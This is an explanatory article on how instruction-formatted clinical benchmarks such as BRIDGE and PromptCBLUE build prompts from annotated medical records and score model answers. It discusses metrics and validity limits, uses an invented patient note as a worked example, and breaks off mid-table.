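# Instruction-formatted clinical benchmarks for large language models: how they are built and scored, and what the scores say about reliability in medicine

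## What is an instruction-formatted clinical benchmark?

An instruction-formatted clinical benchmark tests how well a large language model (a program trained on huge amounts of text to produce text in reply) handles medical writing. Each item pairs a written instruction with a piece of text, such as a hospital note or a patient's message to a doctor. The model answers in words, and a scoring program compares its answer with one that people have recorded as correct. *BRIDGE* (Wu, Gu and colleagues, 2025), the largest multilingual example, tests 95 models on 87 tasks drawn from 59 collections of clinical text in nine languages.

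### One note, eight tasks

Here is an invented note of the kind a hospital doctor might type:

> 67F, SOB x3d, worse lying flat. PMH: AF, T2DM. Denies CP. Meds: metformin 500 mg PO BID, apixaban 5 mg PO BID. Lisinopril started 2 wk ago, stopped d/t cough. O/E bibasal creps, oedema to knees. CXR: pulm congestion. Imp: ?CHF. Plan: furosemide 40 mg IV, echo.

Written in full sentences, the note describes a 67-year-old woman who has been short of breath for three days. Lying flat makes it worse. She has atrial fibrillation (an irregular heartbeat) and type 2 diabetes, and she reports no chest pain. She takes metformin and apixaban by mouth twice a day. She started lisinopril two weeks ago but stopped because of a cough. The doctor hears crackles at the base of both lungs, finds swelling up to the knees and sees congestion on the chest X-ray. The doctor suspects congestive heart failure and plans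 to give an intravenous diuretic and order an ultrasound of the heart.

BRIDGE sorts its tasks into eight types. The examples below show roughly how each type would look for this note, with answers in the style BRIDGE prescribes.

| Task type | What the model has to do | Answer that would count as correct |
|---|---|---|
| Text classification | Choose the diagnosis from a fixed list of diseases | Diagnosis: Heart Failure |
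| Semantic similarity | Rate from 0 to 5 how close "Denies CP" is to "No chest pain reported" | similarity score: 5 |
| Natural language inference (NLI) | Decide whether the lisinopril sentence implies, contradicts or leaves open the statement "She is taking lisinopril" | relation: contradiction |
| Normalization and coding | Match her past illnesses to ICD-10, the international list of diagnosis codes | entity: AF, code: I48; entity: T2DM, code: E11 |
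| Named entity recognition (NER) | Find every problem, treatment and test, and label each one | entity: SOB, type: problem; entity: CXR, type: test; and so on |
| Event extraction | Find every drug together with its details | medication: metformin, dosage: 500 mg, mode: PO, frequency: BID; and so on |
| Question answering | Reply to a message she sends later, such as "Should I restart the lisinopril?" | A reply that resembles the one her doctor gave |
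| Summarization | Condense the record into a short paragraph | A paragraph that resembles the one in the record |

The tasks in this table vary considerably in how much freedom they give the model. In the first three rows, it picks from a short list, so even a random guess is sometimes right. For NER and event extraction, it has to work out how many items there are and copy each one accurately. Coding can also require outside knowledge. In one set of BRIDGE tasks, which uses Spanish radiology reports, the prompt for the coarsest task lists all 22 chapters of ICD-10. At the finer levels, the prompt only describes what a code looks like, so the model has to recall the codes.

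Tasks of the same type can also be quite different. Some classification tasks in BRIDGE involve reading, such as deciding whether a brain scan report describes an acute stroke. Others involve forecasting, such as predicting from the admission note whether a patient will die during the stay. No person or model could get every forecast right, because the note does not contain enough information to determine the outcome.

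Small words can change the meaning of a clinical note. A program that only listed the symptoms mentioned in the invented note would wrongly report that the woman has chest pain. One BRIDGE task therefore requires the model to assign each medical problem one of six statuses, including "present", "absent" and "possible". In the note, chest pain is absent, and heart failure, which the doctor marked with a question mark, is only possible.

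### Clinical text and annotated corpora

Doctors and nurses write notes quickly, for colleagues who know the conventions. They drop subjects and verbs, fill in standard headings and abbreviate heavily, and the abbreviations can be ambiguous ("CP" can mean chest pain or cerebral palsy). Journal articles use much less of this shorthand. *CAS*, which presents a set of French clinical cases, distinguishes between scientific collections, taken from publications, and clinical collections, which document a patient's history and care.

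BRIDGE belongs on the clinical side, though its material is more mixed than "real-world" suggests. Of its 87 tasks, 68 use health record notes or case reports and 19 use online consultations between patients and doctors. Case reports are clinical in content but tend to be tidier than ward notes because their authors write them for publication. A few sources are not records of care. Wu and colleagues state that an expert invented the Norwegian family histories in one dataset and that trained annotators made up the doctor–patient dialogues in another.

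To turn raw notes into a test, people must first decide what the right answers are. They do this by marking up the texts according to written rules, which produces an annotated corpus. In the note above, an annotator might highlight "metformin", label it as a drug and link it to "500 mg". These marks are the reference annotation, which a scoring program later compares with the model's answer. Clinical corpora are scarcer than corpora of scientific papers because, as *SemClinBr* explains, researchers must anonymize personal records and get ethical approval before releasing them. Benchmark builders therefore reuse the same few collections.

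Many of those collections began as shared tasks, competitions where every team receives the same annotated records and builds a system to reproduce the annotations. The best-known series in medicine is i2b2 (Informatics for Integrating Biology and the Bedside), which continued under the name n2c2. For an early task on smoking, in 2006, two lung specialists sorted 928 records into five categories, according to *Developing a cardiovascular disease risk factor annotated corpus*. The 2009 task covered drugs, with their doses, routes, frequencies, durations and reasons. The 2010 task covered problems, treatments and tests, and the relations between them, such as a treatment that worsens a problem. According to *Design of an extensive information representation scheme for clinical narratives*, the 2010 data contained 394 reports for training and 477 for testing.

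According to *Annotating patient clinical records with syntactic chunks and named entities*, the organizers revised the annotation guidelines for the 2009 drug data after medical students annotated a few discharge summaries and reported their difficulties.

Twelve of BRIDGE's 35 English tasks reuse i2b2 or n2c2 data. Most of those records come from hospitals in Boston, and *Applying Natural Language Processing to Textual Data From Clinical Data Warehouses* traces several of the early tasks to one source there, the Partners HealthCare research repository. A good English score therefore depends fairly heavily on how Boston clinicians wrote their notes, in some cases well over a decade ago.

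### From output layers to written instructions

The teams in those competitions built a separate system for each task, and this remained the usual approach for a long time. Even when researchers began using a general pretrained language model as the starting point, they added a new output layer for every task. An output layer is a final component that converts the model's internal numbers into one score per permitted label. If a task has 44 labels, the system always returns one of them, so its output can't be a refusal, rambling text or a label outside the list.

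Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2022) used this method for *CBLUE*, the first broad Chinese suite. They gathered eight tasks from sources including clinical trial criteria, hospital diagnoses, textbooks and search logs. They then fine-tuned 11 pretrained Chinese models, adding an output layer for each task and training the result further on that task's examples. The best model averaged 70.0 across the eight tasks, while a majority vote of three non-experts trained for the purpose reached 77.1.

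Large language models do not fit this arrangement, because they output text. In *PromptCBLUE*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023) rebuilt and extended the suite for these models. They put each text inside a written instruction and turned each structured answer into a short text. They also described the required answer format, which they considered particularly important for extraction tasks, since a program has to read the reply. A single model could attempt all 16 resulting tasks without any change to its design. Most of their experiments still involved fine-tuning, which was justified because smaller open models that had been fine-tuned scored higher than ChatGPT and GPT-4 in 2023.

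BRIDGE extended the approach to nine languages and dropped the fine-tuning, testing each model as its developer released it. Nine of its 16 Chinese tasks also appear in PromptCBLUE. Wu and colleagues posted the first version in April 2025 and revised it that October, and *Nature Biomedical Engineering* published it in June 2026. The newest models in the published results date from September 2025, about nine months before the journal article appeared. The public leaderboard has kept growing, and it listed 107 models when Mass General Brigham, the hospital group behind the project, announced the publication in *New Benchmark Evaluates AI for Everyday Patient Care*.

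The switch from output layers to written answers made medical testing much easier, because anyone can give a new model the same prompt on the day it appears. But a model may now interpret the note correctly and still be marked wrong because the scoring program cannot read the format of its answer.

### Three ways to prompt a model

A prompt is everything the model receives before it starts to answer. In BRIDGE, it contains a description of the task, the clinical text, and an output template that specifies the exact form the answer must take. Wu and colleagues ran every model on every task with three styles of prompt.

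In zero-shot prompting, the model gets the instruction and the text and is told not to explain its answer. Few-shot prompting adds solved examples, in this case five, which the researchers picked at random from outside the test set. For the drug task on the invented note, the model would first see five other records with their completed drug lists. It could infer from them that "BID" should not be changed to "twice daily". Chain-of-thought prompting uses no examples but tells the model to reason step by step before it answers. It might write that breathlessness when lying flat, swollen legs and congested lungs together point to heart failure, then give the diagnosis in the required form.

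These changes to the prompt affect scores without changing the model itself. With five examples, 91 of the 95 models did better than with none, but telling them to reason step by step helped only 11. Newer "reasoning" models complicate the comparison somewhat because they reason even in a zero-shot test. DeepSeek-R1, for instance, is designed to write out intermediate reasoning before its final answer.

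### Exam questions and graded conversations

Reports that an AI "passed" a medical test usually refer to a different kind of benchmark, made from exam questions. MedQA, the most common one, consists of multiple-choice questions from the US medical licensing exam. Each question describes a patient in a few clean sentences that contain what the candidate needs to choose an answer. *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity* (Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues, 2025) examined the 100 most cited papers on medical language models and found that 60% of the studies relied on public benchmarks made from exams. The rest used hospital data. A review in *JAMA*, cited by Stanford University's AI institute, HAI, found real patient data in only 5% of evaluations. Other benchmarks grade health conversations. In HealthBench, released in 2025, the model replies to a simulated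 user and a grader checks the reply against criteria that physicians wrote. Exams mainly test medical knowledge and conversations test advice, while an instruction-formatted benchmark mostly tests whether a model can read a record and report what is in it. A model can do well on one kind of test and poorly on another. DeepSeek-R1 scored 92 on a licensing-exam dataset and 44.2 on BRIDGE, although the two scores are on different scales.

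### Validity, and two meanings of "reliable"

A score is valid if it measures what people take it to measure. Suppose a model lists the woman's drugs correctly but writes "twice daily" where the annotator marked "BID", and the scoring program rejects the entry. The model lost credit for failing to copy the text, so it would be a mistake to conclude that it failed to understand the prescription. The same score can therefore be valid evidence for one conclusion but not for another.

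Alaa and colleagues borrow their vocabulary from psychology, where researchers have long had to justify tests of things they cannot observe directly, such as depression. Content validity is whether the test items represent the whole of the work in question. Six tasks in BRIDGE consist of finding names, dates and similar details so that someone can remove them for privacy. This is useful, but a model's scores on these tasks reveal little about how well it diagnoses patients. Criterion validity is whether success on the test predicts success at the real work. Construct validity was originally a third category, for whether differences in score come from differences in the ability the test is named after. Many theorists now use the term to cover all three.

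Researchers can test whether a model's benchmark score predicts its performance on real cases. Alaa and colleagues matched each MedQA question with ten real progress notes in which the same drug or diagnosis appeared in the doctor's assessment and plan. GPT-4 answered 71% of the exam questions correctly but only 28% of the real cases. Its accuracy was 29% on the real cases whose matching exam question it had answered correctly, so a correct exam answer gave almost no information about its performance on the matching cases. The experiment was a proof of concept that matched questions to patients crudely, and GPT-4 often gave no answer on the real notes. Llama 3's accuracy fell much less, from 54% to 48%. Few benchmark builders have attempted a similar test. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 language model benchmarks, found that only about half of the papers discussed validity,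 and nearly all had a weakness in at least one of the areas it examined.

The word "reliable" has two meanings here that are easy to confuse. A score is reliable if repeating the test would produce the same number. BRIDGE set most models to give their most probable answer every time, which removes most of the randomness, and estimated how much each overall score would shift with a different draw of test items. Gemini-2.5-Flash scored 44.8 without examples, with a 95% interval from 44.1 to 45.6. That interval accounts only for the choice of items, not for how the score might change if someone reworded the instruction.

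A model is reliable in care if it does its job correctly for patient after patient, on the notes of the hospital that uses it, without the rare error that hurts someone. A model can get nearly the same score on every run and still not be safe to trust. For example, it might get 19 of every 20 drug entries right on every run, but its one error is usually a discontinued drug listed as current. For the woman in the note, that error could put lisinopril back on her chart. A score that weights all entries equally would count it the same as a missing "PO".

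## How are annotated medical records turned into prompts with fixed answer templates?

Before testing any model, the builders of an instruction-formatted benchmark make many of the decisions that affect its scores. They choose the collections, divide the records into test items, write the instructions and fix the answer format. BRIDGE and PromptCBLUE both followed these steps but differed in how they found their material and how many wordings they used for each task.

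### Which collections get in

Wu and colleagues started from their own earlier review of clinical text collections, then searched literature databases such as PubMed, competitions such as n2c2, and repositories such as PhysioNet, which hosts medical data for research. They included only collections of text from real medical settings, such as health records, case reports or consultations. They excluded textbooks, social media, and collections that depended mainly on images or genetic data. Each collection also had to be available to other researchers, by download or standard request, so that they could repeat the tests. It needed at least 200 samples to allow reliable statistics.

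The 59 included collections supplied about 1.4 million samples, of which 138,472 are test items. The team followed the dataset's original design or an established variant for most of the 87 tasks, and designed 13 themselves. For one task, they took admission-day notes from Brateca, a large set of Brazilian hospital records, added the patient's age, sex, skin colour, weight and height, and had models predict whether the stay would exceed seven days.

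Privacy narrowed the choice further, which Wu and colleagues say is why several tasks draw on the same records. Six English tasks use one set of 1,304 records from 296 people with diabetes. Ten tasks derive from MIMIC, a database of de-identified records from a Boston hospital. One of those ten is in Russian, translated from an English dataset. All three French tasks come from CAS, the collection of French clinical cases. The 87 tasks therefore provide fewer than 87 independent pieces of evidence.

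Privacy also limits what an outsider can check. For the fully open collections, Wu and colleagues publish every test input with its instruction, plus five solved examples per task. They cannot share the restricted collections, so for those they publish only the task descriptions and where to apply for the data. A developer can still submit a model for testing without seeing any records, but anyone who wants to rerun the whole benchmark must first make several separate applications.

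At least one of the included collections seems too small to meet the size condition. A Mexican set on pneumonia and blood clots in the lung has only 173 records.

### How much of the text comes from real care

The condition about real medical settings is also loose, with exceptions beyond the invented Norwegian histories and English dialogues. The table below lists 11 tasks whose text is invented or was never part of a patient's care, with the document label that Wu and colleagues assigned to each and the origin they describe in their supplement.

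| Tasks | Document label in BRIDGE | Origin of the text |
|---|---|---|
| NorSynthClinical (two tasks) and NorSynthClinical-PHI | Health record note | Norwegian family histories of heart disease, invented by a specialist |
| GraSSCo_PHI | Discharge summary, case report | Fictional German discharge summaries |
| MTS-Dialog (three tasks) | Consultation record | English dialogues that trained annotators made up from existing notes |
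| RuDReC | Consultation record | Reviews that users of a Russian website wrote about drugs |
| MEDIQA 2019-RQE | Consultation record | Pairs of health questions, some from the public and some from lists of frequently asked questions |
| RuMedDaNet | Health record note | Russian passages on subjects such as anatomy and biochemistry, with yes/no questions |
| CHIP-CTC | Health record note | Chinese clinical trial documents |

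These tasks make up about an eighth of the benchmark, so they have a modest effect on an overall score, but they make up most of the tasks in some of the smaller languages. All three Norwegian tasks are synthetic, and two of them share a single text of 477 sentences. Of the four Russian tasks, one uses drug reviews, another general medical passages, and a third translated sentences from Boston. Only the fourth uses notes that Russian-speaking clinicians wrote about their own patients, drawn from the histories of about 60 patients at a children's health centre.

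BRIDGE's headline counts need the same correction. Its 19 tasks from "real-world online patient-doctor consultation records" include the three with made-up dialogues, the one with drug reviews and the one with question pairs, which leaves 14. Among the other 68 tasks, 19 carry only the label "case report". Three of these use Japanese medication incident reports, which are authentic but are not case reports in the usual sense.

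A reasonable argument for including synthetic text is that invented records expose no patient, so researchers can share them freely. Without such records, BRIDGE would have no Norwegian text. Tasks that involve finding names and addresses also need some invented details, because a shared dataset cannot reveal the real ones. In the 2014 n2c2 records, for example, realistic substitutes replace real identities, and the rest of the notes are unchanged.

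Replacing a name is a much smaller change than writing the whole note, though. Wu and colleagues justify BRIDGE on the grounds that exam questions lack the "noisy notes, abbreviations, acronyms, and non-standard expressions" of clinical text. A text that one specialist writes for a dataset probably contains fewer of these than notes typed by many tired doctors. A high score on the Norwegian data is therefore weak evidence that a model can handle notes from a Norwegian ward.

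### From record to test item

Many collections come with an official division into training and test data. Wu and colleagues kept it wherever it existed, so that others could compare the results directly with earlier work. Elsewhere they applied a rule based on size:

| Samples in the collection | Share used for testing |
|---|---|
| More than 2,000 | 10%, chosen at random |
| 1,000 to 2,000 | 20%, chosen at random |
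| Fewer than 1,000 | Everything except 20 samples, held back as a pool for few-shot examples |

The Mexican set follows the last row, with 20 of its 173 records removed to leave 153 test items, the smallest test set in BRIDGE. The largest, from an English consultation website, has 11,199. The team made exceptions for some big sources. For the two MIMIC tasks on length of stay and death in hospital, they picked 1,000 cases from an official test set of 8,669.

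A "sample" can be a whole document, a passage or a single sentence. The 63 fictional German summaries supply 329 test items, and another German collection of 150 discharge summaries from cancer patients supplies 880. Neither collection would have met the 200-sample minimum if the team had counted documents. Splitting documents also changes the task, because a model that sees one passage cannot use the rest of the record to interpret it.

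As a result, how much a model must read and write per item varies widely. In MedNLI, an inference task, the average input is 27 words and the correct answer is two words. In a task on drugs and their side effects, the average input is about 2,175 words. For the drug lists of the 2009 i2b2 competition, the average correct answer is 456 words, all in the prescribed format.

Next, the team turned each sample, including any information stored in database columns, into plain text with labelled fields such as "Chief Complaint" and "Examination". One Chinese task, for instance, merges 17 categories of information, from vital signs to family history, into a single case report. The model then has to choose which of ten diseases the hospital's physician diagnosed.

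This preparation makes some inputs tidier than what a clinician would see. The inputs to the two MIMIC outcome tasks are called "admission notes", but the dataset's builders extracted them from discharge summaries, keeping the parts that a doctor would have known when the patient arrived. In a task on acute abdominal pain, the model receives the history, physical examination and radiology reports together, then chooses among four diagnoses. A doctor on the ward would have had to decide which scans to order and consider far more than four diseases.

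Benchmark builders can also remove difficult cases. For a gout task, doctors had read short descriptions of why patients came to an emergency department and judged whether each patient was having a gout flare. They labeled some descriptions "unknown". Wu and colleagues removed that option, leaving only "Yes" and "No". They explained that those entries usually contained no useful clinical information and that the label might confuse models. The task therefore no longer tests whether a model can recognize that a note does not contain the answer, which a hospital would want to know.

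### The instruction and the output template

Every BRIDGE prompt begins with the kind of text and, if it is not English, the language. A description of the task follows, then a line about whether to reason first, and finally the output template. In the zero-shot and few-shot versions, the line about reasoning is "Return your answer in the following format. DO NOT GIVE ANY EXPLANATION". For chain-of-thought prompting, the team replaced only this line, so any difference in score comes from the request to reason.

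The team wrote the task descriptions using the original dataset papers and annotation guidelines. They kept a description in its original language where one was available and otherwise wrote in English. They used short, plain wording to reduce the chance that the phrasing would favour some models over others.

The output template depends on the type of task. These are real examples from the supplement:

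| Task type | Example | Output template | Choices listed in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text classification | Acute abdominal pain | Diagnosis: disease | Four diseases |
| Semantic similarity | Japanese sentence pairs | similarity score: score | 0 to 5 |
| NLI | MedNLI | relation: label | Three relations |
| Normalization and coding, whole document | Spanish radiology reports | ICD-10 block: code 1, code 2, ..., code N | None |
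| Normalization and coding, each mention | Spanish cancer cases | entity: ..., code: ...; | None |
| NER | Portuguese neurology notes | entity: ..., type: ...; | 13 types |
| Event extraction | Side effects in case reports | drug: ..., adverse effect: ...; | None |
| Question answering | English online consultations | doctor: ... | None |
| Summarization | Hospital stay | BHC: ... (brief hospital course) | None |

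The templates replace the many answer formats of the original datasets. The code that Wu and colleagues published still needs a separate script for each task to extract the answers.

Some templates help the model more than others. In one Chinese task, the team hid the names of the drugs that a doctor recommended during an online consultation, and the model has to fill them in from a list of 70. The prompt specifies that there are as many drugs as gaps, which gives away the number of answers. Most extraction prompts do not include this information.

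The task types are a little rough. One German task requires four fields for each entity, and Wu and colleagues list it under NER, although they describe it as event extraction in their notes on its construction. A French task in which the model copies out the passages that reveal a patient's sex, reason for admission and outcome counts as summarization. Because the type determines the metric, the French answers are scored for word overlap, as a free summary would be, although the task is really to find the right passages.

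Some of the 87 prompts also fit their data badly. The prompt for CLIP, a task on follow-up actions after a hospital stay, labels the input a patient's discharge summary, but the average input is 21 words, about one sentence. The CHIP-CTC prompt has the model identify the trial criterion that a "clinical text" meets, whereas Zhu and colleagues, who use the same dataset in PromptCBLUE, describe the task as classifying the eligibility criteria themselves. In the printed prompt for the Norwegian family histories, one of the ten labels is misspelled as "EMPORAL" instead of "TEMPORAL". If the reference answers use the correct spelling, a model that follows the prompt exactly will lose credit.

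### PromptCBLUE's many wordings

Zhu and colleagues didn't need to search for datasets because they started from the existing CBLUE suite. Of the 16 tasks they recast, five involve extracting or standardizing medical terms, three involve classification, and four involve the relation between two texts, such as whether two patients' questions mean the same thing. Two more require the model to determine which symptoms mentioned in a dialogue the patient actually has. The last two require the model to write free text, either a report on a consultation or a doctor's next reply.

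Their main addition was a large stock of prompts. Three computer science graduate students each wrote about two templates per task, making them as varied as they could. Two medical experts and a senior language researcher reviewed the templates and sent unsuitable ones back for correction. ChatGPT then rephrased each of the six templates ten times, and the same panel reviewed those versions. A task could therefore have up to 66 wordings.

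The team combined the templates with the medical texts and drew items at random from the resulting pool. Because large models are slow and expensive to run, they limited each task to between 3,000 and 5,000 training items and between 600 and 800 test items. They stored every item as a record with six fields. Here is an invented example in English, modelled on a task about what a speaker in a consultation is trying to do:

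| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| input | The full prompt: an instruction, the permitted intentions and the sentence "How long has he had the fever?" |
| target | Asking about symptoms |
| answer_choices | The list of permitted intentions |
| sample_id | The item's number |
| task_type | The kind of task this was in CBLUE |
| task_dataset | IMCS-V2-DAC, the name of the original dataset |

During a test, the model receives only the "input" field. The "target" field holds the answer it should produce, or at least include in its reply. The team keeps the test targets private. The "answer_choices" field is empty for tasks without a fixed set of labels, such as writing a report. The remaining fields are for bookkeeping.

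BRIDGE gives every model the same single prompt for a task, which makes the comparison simple but ties the result to that prompt. If a model misinterprets it, the error affects every item. PromptCBLUE varies the wording across items, so a poor phrasing affects only some of them, and the task score reflects performance across a range of instructions. This variation requires a lot of reviewing, and 66 versions of each prompt would be hard to produce for BRIDGE's 87 tasks in nine languages.

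### One sentence from annotation to target

Suppose a later note about the woman with suspected heart failure contains the sentence "Denies chest pain at rest; chest pain on exertion since May." An annotator marks both mentions of chest pain as medical problems, then labels the first "absent" and the second "conditional", the label in the 2010 i2b2 data for a problem that occurs only under certain circumstances.

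Annotation software usually stores such marks as positions in the text. Another common method is to tag every word, or every character in Chinese, as the beginning of a mention, the inside of one or neither. Here "chest" would be a beginning, "pain" an inside and "Denies" neither. A conversion in the style of BRIDGE would then go as follows:

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Annotation | Characters 8 to 17: problem, absent. Characters 28 to 37: problem, conditional |
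| Instruction | Extract the medical problems and assign each to one of six categories, which the prompt defines in a sentence apiece |
| Output template | problem: ..., type: ...; |
| Target string | problem: chest pain, type: absent; problem: chest pain, type: conditional; |

The target string is easy to read and to compare with a model's reply, but it omits the positions, so it no longer shows which mention each judgment refers to. A model could get the note backwards, marking the first mention as conditional and the second as absent, as if the woman had chest pain only at rest. Its answer would contain the same two entries in a different order, so it would get full marks for a serious misreading unless the scoring program checks the order.

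### What else the conversion loses

Missing positions also matter in practice, because a doctor checking an extracted diagnosis needs to see where in the note it came from. A program can search the note for the extracted words, but if "chest pain" occurs five times, the search will not show which mention the model extracted. A benchmark without positions cannot measure whether a model can locate its evidence.

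Repeated mentions cause a related problem. A discharge summary may name the same drug in the history, the treatment section and the discharge plan, and an annotator who labels each mention by its position marks all three. Most of BRIDGE's extraction prompts do not specify whether the model should list such a drug once or three times, and either answer would be sensible for a reader who wants to know what the patient takes.

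Mentions can also be nested. In "lung cancer", an annotator might mark the whole phrase as a disease and "lung" as a body part. A flat list can hold both entries but cannot show that one lies within the other, because the entry "lung" would look the same if it came from a separate remark about a lung scan.

The greatest loss is probably the annotation guideline, which settles hundreds of small questions, such as whether "severe" belongs to the symptom or counts as a separate detail. One of BRIDGE's Chinese prompts keeps several such rules, including that the word for "dizziness" should stay in one piece even though it contains the character for "head", and that vague phrases such as "no other discomfort" do not count as findings. Few prompts are this thorough. For the Portuguese neurology notes, annotators followed guidelines developed with physicians and linguists, but the model gets only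 the names of 13 categories, including "characterization", "evolution" and "additional observations", with no explanation of what they cover.

Sometimes a prompt keeps part of the annotation guideline but omits the part that made it clear. The relation task from the 2010 i2b2 data uses eight codes. One of them, TrCP, means that a treatment causes a problem, as lisinopril may have caused the woman's cough. The BRIDGE prompt does not state this meaning directly and includes only a remark that the doctor did not give the treatment for the problem "that it ended up causing". A strong model can work out the meaning, but doing so takes an inference that the original annotators did not have to make.

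Solved examples can supply some of what the prompt leaves out. With five examples, Gemini-1.5-Pro's overall score rose from 43.8 to 55.5. Better formatting can explain very little of that gain, because the scoring program could already read 99.4% of the model's answers without examples. Wu and colleagues found that NER and event extraction benefited substantially, and they suggest that the examples clarify definitions and criteria. Some of the improvement may also come from imitating the style of the reference replies and summaries. In both cases, the model could have given a better answer but did not know which answer the annotators wanted. A low zero-shot score on an extraction task can therefore mean that the model misread the note, or that it read it correctly but drew the boundaries in a different place from the annotators.

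## How is a model's answer turned into a score?

In BRIDGE, a model replies with a line of text such as "Diagnosis: Heart Failure". One program extracts the answer, another compares it with the reference annotation, and a formula turns the matches and errors into a score for the task. Benchmark builders make choices at every step, and different choices can give the same replies very different scores.

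### Extracting the answer

The output template lets a script extract the answer. The script can look for the word "Diagnosis" and take whatever follows the colon, or split a drug list at the semicolons and divide each entry into fields. With chain-of-thought prompting, the script must also skip the reasoning that comes before the answer. Some formats need more elaborate scripts. In the competition described in *Overview of the PromptCBLUE Shared Task in CHIP2023* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2023), the model had to first name the kinds of relation in a sentence, then list the matching entries under each kind.

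Builders also differ in how they handle a reply that breaks the format. Wu and colleagues count it as invalid and substitute a random label or an empty answer, depending on the task. *LLM-IE* (Hsu and Roberts, 2025) presents a software package that drops only the malformed entries in a list, so one missing bracket does not necessarily discard every drug the model found.

Del Moral-González, Gómez-Adorno and Ramos-Flores (2025), in *Comparative analysis of generative LLMs for labeling entities in clinical notes*, scored the same replies in two ways. They gave six open models 90 clinical cases, machine-translated from Spanish, and asked for lists of diseases, symptoms and procedures. Under the loose rule, a program took each term in the reference and searched for it anywhere in the reply, ignoring its type. Under the strict rule, the program read only entries in the requested format and also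 checked the type. Mixtral, the best model, got an F1 of 0.53 under the loose rule and 0.21 under the strict one. (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and falls both when a model misses entities and when it adds wrong ones.)

Bad formatting explains only part of that gap. CodeLlama produced at least one readable entity in 99% of cases, yet its F1 fell from 0.36 to 0.16, so wrong entity types probably caused much of the drop. The loose rule also inflated every model's score, because the program searched only for terms in the reference and had almost no way to detect invented ones.

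### Accuracy, precision and recall

After a script extracts the answers, the metric used to score them depends on the type of task. Wu and colleagues chose one main metric for each type, and only the main metrics count towards a model's overall score.

| Task type | Main metric | Also reported |
|---|---|---|
| Text classification, semantic similarity, NLI, coding of a whole document | Accuracy | Micro F1, macro F1 |
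| NER, event extraction, coding of each mention | Event-level F1 | Subject-level F1 |
| Question answering, summarization | ROUGE-average | BLEU-4, BERTScore |

Accuracy is the share of items that the model got right:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{\text{correct answers}}{\text{all answers}}$$

Wu and colleagues chose accuracy because it directly reflects overall performance at classification. It suits tasks with one right label per text, but it fits some BRIDGE tasks less well. On the similarity scale from 0 to 5, if the annotators gave 5, accuracy treats a nearly right answer of 4 the same as an answer of 0. Coding a whole document is also awkward to score this way, because a report may need several codes. Wu and colleagues used the scikit-learn software library, whose standard accuracy function counts a list of codes as correct only if it includes every right code and no others. If BRIDGE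 applies that function to whole lists, a model that finds four codes out of five gets no more credit than one that finds none. This might be one reason why the best zero-shot score for normalization and coding was only 9.9 out of 100.

The other classification metrics rest on three counts. For any label, such as "acute stroke", a true positive (TP) is a case that the model labelled correctly, a false positive (FP) is a case that it wrongly gave that label, and a false negative (FN) is a case that it missed. Then:

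$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP} \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN}$$

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}} = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN}$$

Precision is the share of the model's answers that are right, and recall is the share of the right answers that the model found. F1 is their harmonic mean, which stays close to the lower of the two. A model with a precision of 1.0 and a recall of 0.1 has an F1 of 0.18, while the ordinary average would be 0.55.

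A task with several labels needs a way to combine the results for each label. Micro F1 adds up the counts for all labels and applies the formula once, so common labels affect the score most. Macro F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores for each label, so a rare label counts as much as a common one. When every text has exactly one label, micro F1 equals accuracy, because each wrong answer is a false positive for one label and a false negative for another. Micro F1 therefore adds no information beyond accuracy in most of BRIDGE's classification tasks.

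Macro F1 can differ sharply from accuracy when one label is rare. Suppose 10 of 100 brain scan reports describe an acute stroke. Model A answers "no stroke" every time. Model B finds 8 of the 10 strokes but raises 12 false alarms.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 90 | 86 |
| Accuracy | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| F1 for "stroke" | 0.00 | 0.53 |
| F1 for "no stroke" | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| Macro F1 | 0.47 | 0.73 |

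Model A would rank first on BRIDGE's main metric, accuracy, even though it would be useless for finding strokes. A reader would have to look up the macro F1 to notice the problem. Macro F1 also has a weakness, because rare labels provide few cases to measure. With only 10 strokes in the test set, each additional stroke a model finds raises its recall for strokes by 0.1.

### Scoring a list of findings

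In extraction tasks, the model returns a list that may be longer or shorter than the reference list. Wu and colleagues calculate two versions of F1. Subject-level F1 checks only whether the model named the right entities. Event-level F1 also requires every attribute to be right, such as an entity's type or a drug's dose. They chose event-level F1 as the main metric because it covers both entities and their attributes.

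A short extract from the invented note reads, "SOB x3d, worse lying flat. Denies CP. Imp: ?CHF." In this example, the annotators marked three findings and a model returned four.

| Reference | Model's answer | Right finding? | Right finding and status? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOB, present | SOB, present | Yes | Yes |
| CP, absent | CP, absent | Yes | Yes |
| CHF, possible | CHF, present | Yes | No |
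| (none) | worse lying flat, present | No | No |

At the subject level, three of the model's four answers are right, so precision is 3/4. It found all three reference findings, so recall is 3/3, and F1 is 0.86. At the event level, only two answers are right, so precision falls to 2/4, recall to 2/3 and F1 to 0.57.

The wrong status for heart failure counts as two errors, because "CHF, present" is a false positive and the missing "CHF, possible" is a false negative. If the model had left out heart failure, it would have returned three findings, two of them correct, and its event-level F1 would have risen to 0.67. A model therefore scores higher for omitting a finding than for reporting it with one wrong detail. That may be right for a diagnosis the doctor only suspected, but it seems wrong for a drug reported with the correct name and dose but the wrong route.

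The number of attributes also affects the score. If a model gets each field right 90% of the time and its errors are independent, it will get a two-field entry entirely right 81% of the time but a five-field entry only 59% of the time. So a lower score on event extraction than on NER does not necessarily mean that the model understood the notes less well. The best zero-shot scores were 31.8 for event extraction and 49.4 for NER.

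BRIDGE pools the counts from all the notes before calculating F1. *ViBMR* (2026), which presents a collection of Vietnamese brain scan reports, calculates F1 for each report and then averages the results. If a model finds all ten problems in one note and misses the only problem in another, its F1 is 0.95 with pooling and 0.50 with averaging. Pooling gives more weight to patients with long problem lists, whereas averaging by note weights every patient equally.

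### Exact and relaxed matching

The scoring program needs a rule for what counts as a match. Suppose an annotator marked "chest pain on exertion" and the model returned "chest pain". Exact matching treats the answer as wrong and counts both a false positive and a false negative. Relaxed matching treats it as correct, because it usually requires only some overlap and the right type.

To measure how much this matters, Hsu and Roberts gave Llama-3.1-70B eight solved examples and tested it on two competition datasets from i2b2 and n2c2, sending it the notes one sentence at a time.

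| Task | Exact F1 | Relaxed F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Drugs and their side effects (2018) | 0.715 | 0.805 |
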